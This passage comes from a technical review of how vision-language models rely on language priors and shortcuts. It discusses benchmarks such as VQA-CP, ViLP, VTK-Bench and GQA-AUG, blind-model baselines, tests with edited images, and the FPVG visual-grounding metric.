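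The gap in scores between the easy questions and the counterexamples is weaker evidence that models use these rules. Most yes/no questions are in the easy set, while the counterexamples include most questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why", which are harder to answer by any method. Some counterexamples also result from detector errors, such as labelling a scooter as a skateboard. With human labels for the objects, BUTD scored 37.8% on the counterexamples, still far below its 77.5% on the easy questions.

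Better evidence comes from comparing a model's answers with those of a rule, including on examples where the rule is wrong. One rule answers "skateboarding" if the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It matches 31 validation examples and is wrong on four of them, but BUTD and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer every time. The question-only model never did, and mostly answered "baseball", so the image must have influenced the other two models. But this rule is one of the closest matches among more than a million, and some perfect matches on a handful of counterexamples could arise by chance.

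A high score on the counterexamples would show that a model resists rules built from question words and detected objects. It might still use shortcuts based on colour, texture or scene layout, which these rules don't cover. VQA-CP has the same limitation, since the mined rules still answer between 22% and 23% of its test questions correctly, more than the question-only model does. Passing either test is evidence only that a model resists the shortcut the test's designers targeted, provided a reversed prior has been ruled out.

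### Tests for current vision-language models

VQA-CP is hard to apply to current models because it works only if the researcher controls the training data. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) uses VQA-CP v2 and the counterexamples as shifted tests for PaliGemma, an open vision-language model from Google. It fine-tunes the model on VQA v2 and finds no loss of accuracy on the shifted tests. But the VQA-CP test questions come from VQA v2, so a model fine-tuned on the ordinary VQA v2 training set may have seen some of them. It has also seen both "baseball" and "tennis" as answers to "What sport is", so its priors have not been reversed.

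Newer tests usually change the pictures instead. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) introduces ViLP, which has 300 questions with three answers each. One is the answer that prior knowledge suggests. The other two are unusual, and an image generator supplies pictures that support them. A statement before each question points towards the usual answer. Always avoiding the usual answer worked on VQA-CP, but on ViLP a model that does this will be wrong when that answer is correct, and it still has to choose between the other two.

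Because of ViLP's opening statements, a model that gives the usual answer may be relying on either the text in front of it or what it learned in training. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by extending ViLP so that the image, the accompanying text and prior knowledge each support a different answer. It also includes a question without the image or the text, to check that the model has the expected prior. This check partly makes up for not knowing the answer frequencies in the model's training data.

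Lu and colleagues tested 11 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Most of them made more errors that followed prior knowledge than errors that followed misleading text. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL were misled by the text much less often, but their reliance on prior knowledge did not fall steadily with size. The benchmark has only 300 samples, and the results don't cover the largest commercial models.

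Other recent tests use associations similar to the mined rules. *ReactBench* (2026) searches image annotations for pairs of objects that often occur together and for the usual attributes of objects, then uses edited images to break these associations. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) also edits images to separate objects that usually appear together, and measures the effect on object recognition. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) relies on common knowledge instead, and asks models to count the legs of 91 kinds of animal, each shown with an extra leg. It shows every picture at three resolutions to help check whether errors come from poor visibility.

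All of these tests require someone to specify the association first, by hand or by choosing what to search for. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to find shortcuts without this step. It trains a blind model on part of a benchmark's text and tests it on the rest, repeating this until every question has a score for how easy it is to guess. On VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates, this training raised a blind model's accuracy by 17.9 points. After the designers revised the benchmark using these scores, a fine-tuned model's accuracy without visual input fell from 44.7% to 32.0%. On MMMU, which requires a lot of factual knowledge, the blind model learned little from the text. But GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably using knowledge from its own training, which a search of the benchmark could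 not reveal.

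## Evidence from removing or altering the image or the question

Researchers can test a model by changing its input, even when they can't control its training data. They can withhold the image, change the thing the question is about, or change something that should not affect the answer, then compare the model's answers before and after. This also works on closed models, so much of the recent evidence comes from such experiments.

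### Removing the image

In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models the questions and answer options from three multiple-choice video benchmarks, but not the videos. The designers of one benchmark, VideoMME, had tried to filter out questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the video.

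| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Some questions can be answered without the video because their wording gives clues. If the question is how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, "it becomes more colorful" is a safe choice. Others can be answered from general knowledge, for example that a person climbing down a cliff relies on a rope. Newer models do better without the video than older ones, so removing the questions that one generation of models can answer this way doesn't ensure that the next generation will need the video.

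Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40–60% of such questions from the text alone, but that range includes lucky guesses. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the answers to a share w of the VideoMME questions and guessed at random among four options on the rest. Its accuracy of 0.582 would then equal w + (1 − w)/4, so w is about 0.44. The same calculation gives about 0.31 for GPT-5.

These scores show how many of a benchmark's questions a model answers correctly without the video, but they don't show that it ignores the video when it has one. A model that can guess that a climber is using a rope may still use the video to answer. If a model's accuracy is f with the video and b without it, then it answered at least f − b of the questions correctly only when it had the video, but it may have used the video on all of them. Zhang and colleagues call f − b the visual gain, and report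 that it often stays flat or falls in larger or newer models, which they take as a sign of poor progress in video understanding. However, if two models both score 85% with the video, and the older one scores 50% without it and the newer one 60%, the newer model has a smaller visual gain but the same accuracy on the full task.

Models may also fail to use clues in a benchmark's text that reveal the answer. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 images with three captions: a sarcastic one, a literal one and a mismatched one taken from a similar picture. The model has to decide whether a caption is sarcastic about the image. A classifier trained on the captions alone was right 99.6% of the time, presumably because the sarcastic captions came from social media and a captioning model wrote the literal ones. But without training on the task, three of the four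 small open vision-language models tested judged both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption correctly for only 7.4% to 13.4% of images, because they nearly always answered "no".

The image alone can also reveal the answer. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether models recognise questions that can't be answered from the image. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal representation of either the question alone or the image alone, to predict whether the question was answerable. On a benchmark called MM-UPD, the question-only probe was right 90% of the time. On one category of TUBench, another benchmark, the image-only probe was right more than 99% of the time, because the designers had made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. He and Chen filtered their own benchmark, VAD-R, until both probes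 scored about 48%, close to chance.

Another approach keeps the video and removes the text options. In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models what happens before or after an action in a video. When they replaced the written options with frames from the video, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by more than 40 percentage points. More than half of the models they tested on this visual version scored below chance. But the visual version is also a different task, because one of its wrong options shows the correct frames in reverse order, and a short description such as "opens the door" has no obvious reversed form. The fall therefore reflects both the loss of clues in the text and the difficulty of comparing several sequences of frames. Chakraborty and colleagues say they do not directly address language shortcuts.

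### Whether a model combines its inputs

A model can use both the question and the image without relating them to each other. For example, the word "colour" might raise the scores of all colours, and a picture of a banana might raise the scores of "yellow" and "banana". Together, these increases favour "yellow", which is correct if the banana is the only thing in the picture. If the picture also contains a red apple, the score of "red" rises as well, and the model needs to relate the question to a particular object to choose between the two colours.

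Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a test for this. They replace a model's score f(t, v), for text t and image v, with the closest approximation that is the sum of a text-only part and an image-only part. For a dataset of N questions and images, this additive projection is

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ).

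The first term is the question's average score across all the images, and the second is the image's average score across all the questions. The third is the overall average, which the first two terms would otherwise count twice. If the projected scores give less accurate answers than the original ones, the model was getting some of its correct answers by combining the image and the question.

Suppose we have two pictures and two questions. Picture 1 shows a yellow banana and a green apple, and picture 2 shows a green banana and a yellow apple. Let f be the model's score for "yellow" minus its score for "green", so the model answers "yellow" when f is positive.

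| Question | Picture 1: score | Picture 2: score | Picture 1: projected | Picture 2: projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the banana? | +3 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| What colour is the apple? | −3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

All four of the original answers are correct, though the model is more confident when the colours are the usual ones. The average score is +1 for the banana question, −1 for the apple question, and zero for each picture and overall. Projection leaves only the answer prior, so the model answers yellow for every banana and green for every apple, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. No sum of a text part and an image part could get all four right, because neither the question nor the picture alone indicates the correct answer.

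*MultiViz* (2022) describes a related criterion based on derivatives. A model f combines its inputs if the effect of a small change in the text t depends on the image v, so that ∂²f/∂t∂v is nonzero for some inputs. In a purely additive model, this derivative is zero for all inputs.

Combining the image and the question doesn't prove that a model is reasoning, since a lookup table with four entries would produce the same scores as the model in the example. Many of the shortcuts that Dancette and colleagues mined also combine the inputs, such as answering "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. Accuracy can also stay the same after the projection even if a model combines its inputs. Suppose a model using this shortcut gives "tennis" a score of 1 when both the words and the racket are present, and 0 otherwise. The projection changes the 1 to 0.75,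 and the zeros to 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. If the model answers "tennis" whenever the score is above 0.5, none of its answers change.

The method also requires a lot of computation. With 1,000 questions, the model must score a million question-image pairs, and many make little sense, such as a question about a clock tower with a picture of a pizza. The method is better suited to models that score a fixed list of answers than to models that write free text.

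### Changing what the question is about

A more direct test is to change what the question asks about and see whether the answer changes too. *Vision Language Models are Biased* tested five leading models of early 2025 this way: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On unedited pictures, all five identified familiar things and counted their parts with 100% accuracy. On edited pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers fit the familiar version. When the edit gave an animal one extra leg, accuracy was 1.01% for birds and 2.50% for mammals.

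The same study included optical illusions, half in their standard form and half altered so that the right answer was the opposite. A model that always gives the textbook answer gets half of these right, and the models performed at about that level. Testing only the standard illusions would have made the models look much better than they were, and testing only the altered ones would have made them look much worse.

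Alzahrani and colleagues tested sixteen models, many of them from 2026, on 554 pairs of pictures, including the four-eared rabbit. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the original pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors matched the usual number. Each question had four options, so errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones would have matched it only a third of the time. When the models had to supply the number without options, about 74% of errors still matched the usual one, so the options did not cause the pattern.

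Accuracy varied by subject, at 20% for insects and other bugs and 82% for housing. The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed and for 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

The newer models did better on these pictures than the older ones did in the 2025 study, but the two sets of pictures differ, so the scores don't measure progress. Within most of the open model families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, though not Gemma 3, larger models were more accurate on edited pictures and gave the usual number less often. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, did worse than the best open ones, which still got more than a third of the edited pictures wrong. By mid-2026 the gap may have narrowed but had not closed, at least for counting, although the test did not include the strongest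 models available now.

### Whether the failure is one of sight

One objection is that edited pictures are unnatural. A vision encoder trained on millions of pictures of ordinary rabbits may represent a four-eared one badly, leaving the model to guess how many ears there are. Some of the results fit this explanation. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, accuracy was 69% when the right answer was two but 20% when it was seven or more, as one would expect if counting were difficult. *Vision Language Models are Biased* also tested grids in which every cell but one follows a pattern, and the models often reported that the odd cell followed it too. The researchers had just invented these grids, so the models could not have learned in training what the cells should contain. These errors therefore look more like coarse vision than reliance on training data.

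People saw each picture for only a few seconds, and their majority answer was nearly always right. Badly drawn pictures are therefore not the main cause, though weak vision in the models could still be.

Better evidence comes from changes that help a model without adding visual detail. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points, and the share of answers that gave the usual number fell by 4.8 points. If the models had instead guessed among the other three options, only about a third of those 4.8 points would have become correct answers. Nearly all of them became correct, so the models probably had the visual evidence in these cases and had not been using it.

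Blurring everything except the parts to be counted had the same average effect. Blurring makes the animal harder to recognise, which should weaken the bias towards answering "four", but it may also help the model find the legs. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports a larger gain, of 21.09 points, from removing the background. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" made almost no difference, so recognising the animal in the picture seems to be enough to prompt the usual answer.

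Even when told that the images may be altered, the models reached an average accuracy of only 53.8%. People scored almost the same with the instruction as without it. The instruction also weakens a defence of the models based on Bayes' rule, which is that five-legged dogs are so rare that a careful reasoner with an unclear view might take an apparent fifth leg for a shadow. That rarity does little to justify the mistake once the reasoner knows that the pictures may be altered.

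These changes altered only a small share of the answers, so they don't show how many of the remaining errors are due to poor visual perception. Priors and poor perception may also be hard to separate as causes, since Qu and Xie's results for CLIP suggest that priors affect perception itself.

He and Chen's VAD-R pairs ordinary, unedited photographs with questions, some of which can't be answered from the photograph. When models were told to answer, eight open ones declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three closed ones declined 16.3%. When asked whether each question was answerable, the same groups identified 78.0% and 94.9% of the unanswerable ones. The photographs were the same both times, so poor visual perception can't explain most of the difference. But the closed models also judged almost a third of the answerable questions unanswerable, so part of their apparent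 skill came from a greater tendency to call any question unanswerable. Other AI models generated and checked the questions, and a manual check of 100 test examples found 93% of the annotations accurate.

### Separating prior knowledge from the text

In VTK-Bench, Lu and colleagues set the picture, the text and prior knowledge against each other and test each sample twice. In one example, the usual number of objects is four, the text suggests six and the picture shows eight. In the second test, the text suggests eight and the picture shows six. A model that answers "eight" and then "six" is relying on the picture, one that answers "six" and then "eight" is relying on the text, and one that answers "four" both times is relying on prior knowledge.

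Before the main tests, a model must pass two checks. It must give the usual answer when the picture, the text and prior knowledge all support it, and also when given only a neutral question. Each of the eleven models passed both checks on at least 93% of the samples. The table shows how often six of them gave each kind of answer in the main tests.

| Model | Followed the picture | Followed the text | Followed prior knowledge |
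|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 51.2% | 8.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

Newer Qwen models followed the picture more often than older ones of similar size. The two strongest models hardly ever followed the misleading text, but gave the usual answer in 18% and 28% of cases. Lu and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge is the main cause of the remaining errors.

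The first of two problems with this conclusion is the order of the options. The usual answer is option A in both checks and both main tests, whereas the answer that matches the picture and the one that matches the text swap between B and C. A model that always chose A would pass both checks and appear to rely entirely on prior knowledge. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that models can prefer particular option letters. The strong models can't always be choosing A, since their answers mostly match the picture, but even a mild preference for A would inflate the last column for any model, and shuffling the options would show by how much.

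Second, the checks do not test whether a model can detect the unusual feature. In the first check, a model could get the right answer from the text or prior knowledge alone. In the main tests, a model that can't detect all eight objects still has to choose one of the three answers, so some failures to detect them will count as reliance on text or knowledge. A further check would help separate these failures from actual reliance by pairing the unusual picture with a neutral question and leaving the usual number out of the options.

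### Rewording and other changes that should not matter

Mukhametsharip and colleagues included a sensitivity test and an invariance test in PragMatch. A model should change its answer when a sarcastic caption is replaced with a mismatched one, but not when the change is an added hashtag, a word such as "ironic" or text inside the picture.

The four models did badly on the sensitivity test. Only LLaVA-v1.6 judged both captions for an image correctly more often than the 25% expected from two independent coin flips. It got 74.2% of single captions right but all three captions for only 19.0% of images. Two human annotators judged both captions correctly 71.5% of the time, so the task is not easy for people either. Irrelevant changes also shifted the models' answers, and changes to the text inside the picture shifted them most.

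A model's scores can differ between inputs even when its answers don't. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost always answered "no", but it scored "yes" higher for a sarcastic caption than for a mismatched one in about 90% of comparisons. The difference was too small to change its answer, and it may not depend on the image, since the captions alone are enough to tell the two kinds apart.

Tests of rewording need a control for chance, because a model may give different answers to the same question on different tries. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured both effects in four text-only language models, using seven wordings of each question and five answers per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, one answer was right and the other wrong more often when the two answers came from different wordings than when they came from the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test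 of common misconceptions, this happened in 17.2% of pairs from different wordings and 6.6% of pairs from the same wording, so rewording does not account for all of the 17.2%.

By contrast, *DSV-Mem* (2026) reports that three rewrites of each question changed the accuracy of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model that also takes images, by less than one percentage point. The two results are compatible, because overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If rewording makes 15 correct answers wrong and 15 wrong answers correct, accuracy doesn't change. A test of whether a model has worked out its answers should compare them question by question.

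### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on questions that people find easy. Its 544 questions, some with images, come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order.

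The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the five models' scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family when given four attempts, so they were evidently capable of the tasks.

Part of the drop would be expected from random errors alone. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The drop to 85.8% therefore does not prove that the variants confuse the models, or that their correct answers came from shortcuts. It still matters to users, because someone who relies on a model for the same simple task every day will eventually see it fail.

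Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning before answering helped much less there than on text and symbolic tasks. The 73% depends partly on how many of the questions test perception, but it suggests that many of the best models' remaining errors come from perceiving the image incorrectly rather than from reasoning badly about it. The neon sign is useful because there is no typical answer for a model to fall back on. A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to come from a prior, and the correct one, "green; yellow; white; blue; blue", is very unlikely to be a guess. The high scores on questions like this are fairly strong evidence that current models use the image.

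These results are weaker evidence about how models handle pictures that contradict expectations. The exam was not designed to test images that conflict with a familiar answer, so a model could do well on it and still miscount the legs of a five-legged dog.

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months, but the way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions could make that progress look somewhat larger than it was. In May and June 2026, they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Some of those errors will have happened by chance, and a model that made one will tend to do better on the same question next time, even if it hasn't improved.

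## Evidence on whether answers depend on the relevant part of the image

A model can use an image and still rely on the wrong part of it. Suppose a question is about the field in the background, and the model answers "tennis" because there is a racket in the image. Blanking out the whole image may well change that answer, but this would show only that the answer depended on something in the image. Visual grounding means that an answer depends on the part of the image the question is about. To measure it, researchers remove only that part in one test and everything except that part in another, then compare the answers.

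### Removing the relevant objects

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, proposed a metric called FPVG for models that receive a list of detected objects. They run the model three times on each question: with all the objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only irrelevant ones. If the three answers are a_all, a_rel and a_irrel, the question counts as well grounded when

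a_rel = a_all and a_irrel ≠ a_all.

The rule does not depend on whether a_all is correct. Also considering correctness gives four outcomes, which the table shows for the question "What colour is the banana?" asked about a picture of a green banana.

| All objects | Only the banana | Only irrelevant objects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | "green" | "yellow" | Well grounded, correct |
| "brown" | "brown" | "yellow" | Well grounded, wrong |
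| "green" | "green" | "green" | Badly grounded, correct |
| "yellow" | "yellow" | "yellow" | Badly grounded, wrong |

GQA's annotations list the objects that each question refers to. A detected object is relevant if its box and an annotated box share more than half of their combined area. To keep relevant content out of the third run, Reich and colleagues exclude every box that covers more than a quarter of a relevant object. Their main detector finds an average of 91 objects per image, of which 5 are relevant and 62 irrelevant. The remaining objects appear only in the first run.

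A model that ignores the image always meets the first condition, so the second is needed to detect it. In one experiment, BUTD met the first condition on about 78% of questions, keeping its answer when it received only the relevant objects, but it met both conditions on only about 18%. On about 60% of questions, it met only the first condition, giving the same answer in all three runs.

A model's accuracy does not reliably indicate how well its answers are grounded in the relevant part of the image. OSCAR+, a transformer with large-scale pretraining, answered 70.5% of GQA questions correctly, but only 26.4% of its answers were well grounded. VLR, which applies fixed rules to a description of the detected objects, was less accurate (57.3%), but 36.2% of its answers were well grounded.

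Reich and colleagues also found that grounding matters more when answer frequencies change between training and test. They report ratios of correct to incorrect answers, converted here to accuracies. When BUTD's answers were well grounded, its accuracy fell from 57% with the usual frequencies to 44% with changed ones. When its answers were badly grounded, accuracy fell from 53% to 30%. This would be expected if badly grounded answers came largely from priors. VLR, whose rules do not learn priors, lost almost no accuracy. However, the well and badly grounded answers were to different questions, and missing an object could make an answer both badly grounded and wrong.

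### Reasoning and grounding as separate requirements

Reich and Schultz use these measurements to check whether a test excludes shortcuts. Their framework, Visually Grounded Reasoning, describes an ideal test by the statement

Answer → Reasoning ∧ Grounding,

meaning that a correct answer implies both correct reasoning and good grounding. Reasoning, grounding and the answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight cases. A wrong answer is possible in any of the four rows below, but a correct answer is possible only in the last.

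| Reasoning | Grounding | Can the answer be correct? | FPVG outcome if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Bad | No | Badly grounded, correct |
| Incorrect | Good | No | Well grounded, correct |
| Correct | Bad | No | Badly grounded, correct |
| Correct | Good | Yes | Well grounded, correct |

The statement requires both reasoning and grounding. Without the grounding requirement, it would allow the third row, in which a model reasons correctly from the wrong part of the image. Reich and Schultz reject this case because VQA is by definition about what the image shows. The reasoning requirement excludes the second row, which includes a model that answers "yellow" whenever it detects a banana. When asked the colour of the fruit on a table, this model would give the same answer if the image showed only the banana, and probably a different one if the banana were removed.

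The argument for separating grounding from reasoning holds only if reasoning can be correct even when it starts from the wrong evidence. If choosing the evidence counts as part of reasoning, the case in the third row never occurs and grounding needs no separate condition. The definition in terms of "words and visual objects" allows either reading. The separation is still useful in practice because FPVG can measure grounding without a settled definition of reasoning.

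Three predictions follow for a test without shortcuts:

1. No correct answer is badly grounded.
2. Accuracy equals the share of answers that are both correct and well grounded.
3. Accuracy is no higher than the share of answers that are well grounded.

The second and third predictions follow arithmetically from the first, so they are not independent checks. All three concern only grounding. The banana rule above would satisfy them, because FPVG does not distinguish between reading the banana's colour and merely recognising a banana. A test that meets the predictions may therefore still reward some shortcuts, but one that clearly violates them is suspect.

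### Correct answers that fail the grounding test

Reich and Schultz checked four tests that change or separate answer frequencies, and the results on all four were far from the predictions. The table shows their results for GQA-OOD, the benchmark that scores frequent and rare answers separately. They used a smaller version of LXMERT, which received the name, attributes and position of each detected object instead of its appearance.

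| LXMERT on GQA-OOD | Accuracy | Correct, well grounded | Correct, badly grounded | Badly grounded share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent answers, all questions | 65.54 | 21.31 | 44.23 | 67% |
| Rare answers, all questions | 47.09 | 16.06 | 31.03 | 66% |
| Frequent answers, open questions | 54.87 | 23.33 | 31.54 | 57% |
| Rare answers, open questions | 32.77 | 15.12 | 17.65 | 54% |

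On questions with rare answers, two thirds of the correct responses failed the grounding test, even though accuracy on these questions is supposed to indicate reasoning. Reich and Schultz conclude that shortcuts are rampant in tests that use such questions.

But a model can fail FPVG without having used a shortcut. Suppose a model correctly reads the colour of a yellow banana. In the third run the banana is gone, and the model's best guess is still "yellow". The original answer then counts as badly grounded under FPVG because it did not change, even though the model had used the banana. Now suppose the question is "Is the banana green?" The correct answer is "no", and "no" is still the natural reply when the banana is removed, so even a perfect model would fail.

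The share of failures barely changes between frequent and rare answers. If falling back on the prior explained most failures, they should be much less common for rare answers, because a model that loses its evidence and relies on the prior will usually switch to a frequent answer. Something other than the annotated objects must therefore support many of the correct rare answers. This may be a shortcut based on the surroundings or the wording, or legitimate evidence that the annotations leave out.

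Reich and colleagues give an example of such an omission. For a question about the colour of a football player's jersey, the annotation may mark only one player, although several players in the picture wear the same jersey. If that player is removed, a model can still read the colour from the others. Its answer then stays the same and fails the test, even though it is hardly a guess.

Chance affects the results most when a question has two possible answers. A model that flipped a coin in each run would meet each condition half of the time, so a quarter of its answers would meet both and count as well grounded. It would also get half of the questions right, which would contradict the first prediction even though the model had learned no shortcut. With ten equally likely answers, random guessing would pass FPVG only 9% of the time, whereas 27% of LXMERT's answers to open questions with rare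 answers passed. The open questions are therefore better evidence, and more than half of the correct answers to them were still badly grounded.

Object detector errors also complicate the evidence. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) used a version of GQA that others had redivided so that answer frequencies differ between training and test. The detector had described the relevant objects completely and accurately for only 26% of the test questions. The BUTD model answered 55.9% of these correctly and 43.2% of the whole test, which implies about 39% on the rest. Some of the correct answers in that remainder must have relied on guesses or context. Others may have needed only the part of the description that the detector got right, since the check required every annotated attribute to match, even those irrelevant to the question.

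### A test that changes the relevant object

Reich and Schultz built a new test, GQA-AUG, to make grounding necessary. They selected about 16,000 open GQA questions whose answer names an object in the picture, such as "cat". For each question, they chose up to ten other names from the same category, such as "dog" and "bird", and rewrote the model's description of the relevant objects to match each new answer, leaving the question unchanged. This produced 156,000 modified examples in which neither the wording nor the rest of the scene favours the new answer.

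A method called Infusion uses GQA's human annotations during training to correct wrong descriptions of relevant objects and add missing ones. An Infusion-trained model still receives ordinary detector output on the original test questions, whereas an oracle model works from annotations throughout.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, modified examples | Correct but badly grounded, modified examples |
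|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 41.95 | 13.79 | 4.83 |
| LXMERT with Infusion | 42.17 | 58.66 | 4.22 |
| BUTD | 40.09 | 16.27 | 3.70 |
| BUTD with Infusion | 41.67 | 64.36 | 2.94 |
| VLR (fixed rules) | 39.08 | 81.23 | 3.97 |

Few correct answers on the modified examples are badly grounded, so results on GQA-AUG match the predictions much more closely than results on the older tests do. GQA-AUG also distinguishes between models with similar ordinary accuracy. For example, Infusion improved LXMERT by only 0.2 points on the original questions but more than quadrupled its score on the modified ones.

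The higher scores do not necessarily show much reasoning. The answer is the name of the relevant object, which is already in the model's input, so a model can succeed by finding the right object and copying its name. VLR's rules do this kind of retrieval. The modified examples are also easier in one respect, because the relevant description is always correct, whereas on the original questions it is often wrong. This is probably why VLR scores twice as high on them as on the original questions.

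LXMERT's 13.79% could also reflect a sensible response to unreliable input. In ordinary training the detector is unreliable, so discounting a description that conflicts with the rest of the scene can improve accuracy. If the detector reports an elephant on a sofa, for example, "cat" may be more likely to be correct. Infusion makes the descriptions of relevant objects reliable, and the model learns to rely on them. Some of the improvement could therefore come from greater reliance on the input rather than a new ability to reason about it.

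Reich and Schultz interpret a well-grounded wrong answer on this test as a sign of weak reasoning. Such answers made up about 10% of LXMERT's answers to the modified examples before Infusion and 2.6% after it. The interpretation is fairly plausible here because the input contains the correct name. It would be much weaker on ordinary questions, where a model may rely on the right object but misread it, or answer "boy" where the annotation has "man". Reich and colleagues accept both as cases of good grounding with a wrong answer.

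### Training models to use the right regions

If poor grounding causes errors, training a model to use the relevant regions should help. Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, appeared to confirm this. They measure how sensitive the model's answer is to each region and penalise the model when the most influential regions are not those that people consider important. Both considerably improved the BUTD model's results on VQA-CP v2, where answers common in training are usually wrong in the test set.

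Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with deliberately useless guidance. In one version they inverted the human importance scores, so that the model learned to favour irrelevant regions, and in another they used random scores. BUTD scored 40.1% without any of this training.

| Regions favoured in training | HINT | SCR |
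|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 |

The gains were the same even when the random scores changed on every pass through the training data. The versions also tended to get the same questions right, with about 90% agreement. The improvement therefore cannot have come from directing the model to the relevant regions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation, meaning that the extra penalty makes the model fit its training data less closely. With HINT, accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. A model that relies less on the training priors does better on a test that reverses them. To check this explanation, they replaced the region-based penalty with one that penalised the model for giving any answer a high score, including the correct one. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions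 raised test accuracy to 48.9%. On VQA v2, where the priors stay the same between training and test, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy by about three points.

Training on relevant regions improved grounding somewhat. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant. By this measure, the versions trained on relevant regions did better than the others, but only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded. The better grounding brought no visible gain in accuracy. This is consistent with Reich and Schultz's framework, in which a model must also reason correctly about the region it uses.

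Reich and Schultz point out that the guidance was often wrong, so the result does not show that grounding is useless. Researchers usually mark a detected object as relevant because of its position, without checking what the detector identified it as. In GQA, matching by position gave an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, but only 2.6 when the content also had to match. A method could therefore be training a model to answer "cow" from a region that the detector had labelled as something else.

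The same methods helped more with corrected training input. On test questions with complete information and changed answer frequencies, HINT went from lowering BUTD's accuracy by 1.1 points to raising it by 1.6, and SCR's gain rose from 0.2 points to 1.8. The gain from VisFIS, which combines several grounding objectives, rose from 1.7 points to 6.3. But correcting the input without any grounding method added 6.6 points, so much of the earlier problem came from the input. Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit on a second dataset, which had human-written questions and much sparser annotations.

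### Current vision-language models

Current models receive patches of the image instead of a list of objects, so researchers hide or blur regions. *DocAttriBench* (2026), which uses questions about documents, comes closest to FPVG's two conditions. It masks either everything except the evidence for an answer or only the evidence, and measures the change in the answer's average log-probability per token. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking everything except the evidence raised this average by 0.061, while masking only the evidence lowered it by 0.914, which multiplies the probability of each token by about 0.4 on average. Masking the evidence made the answer less likely in 98.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 88.9% for InternVL2.5-8B, another open model.

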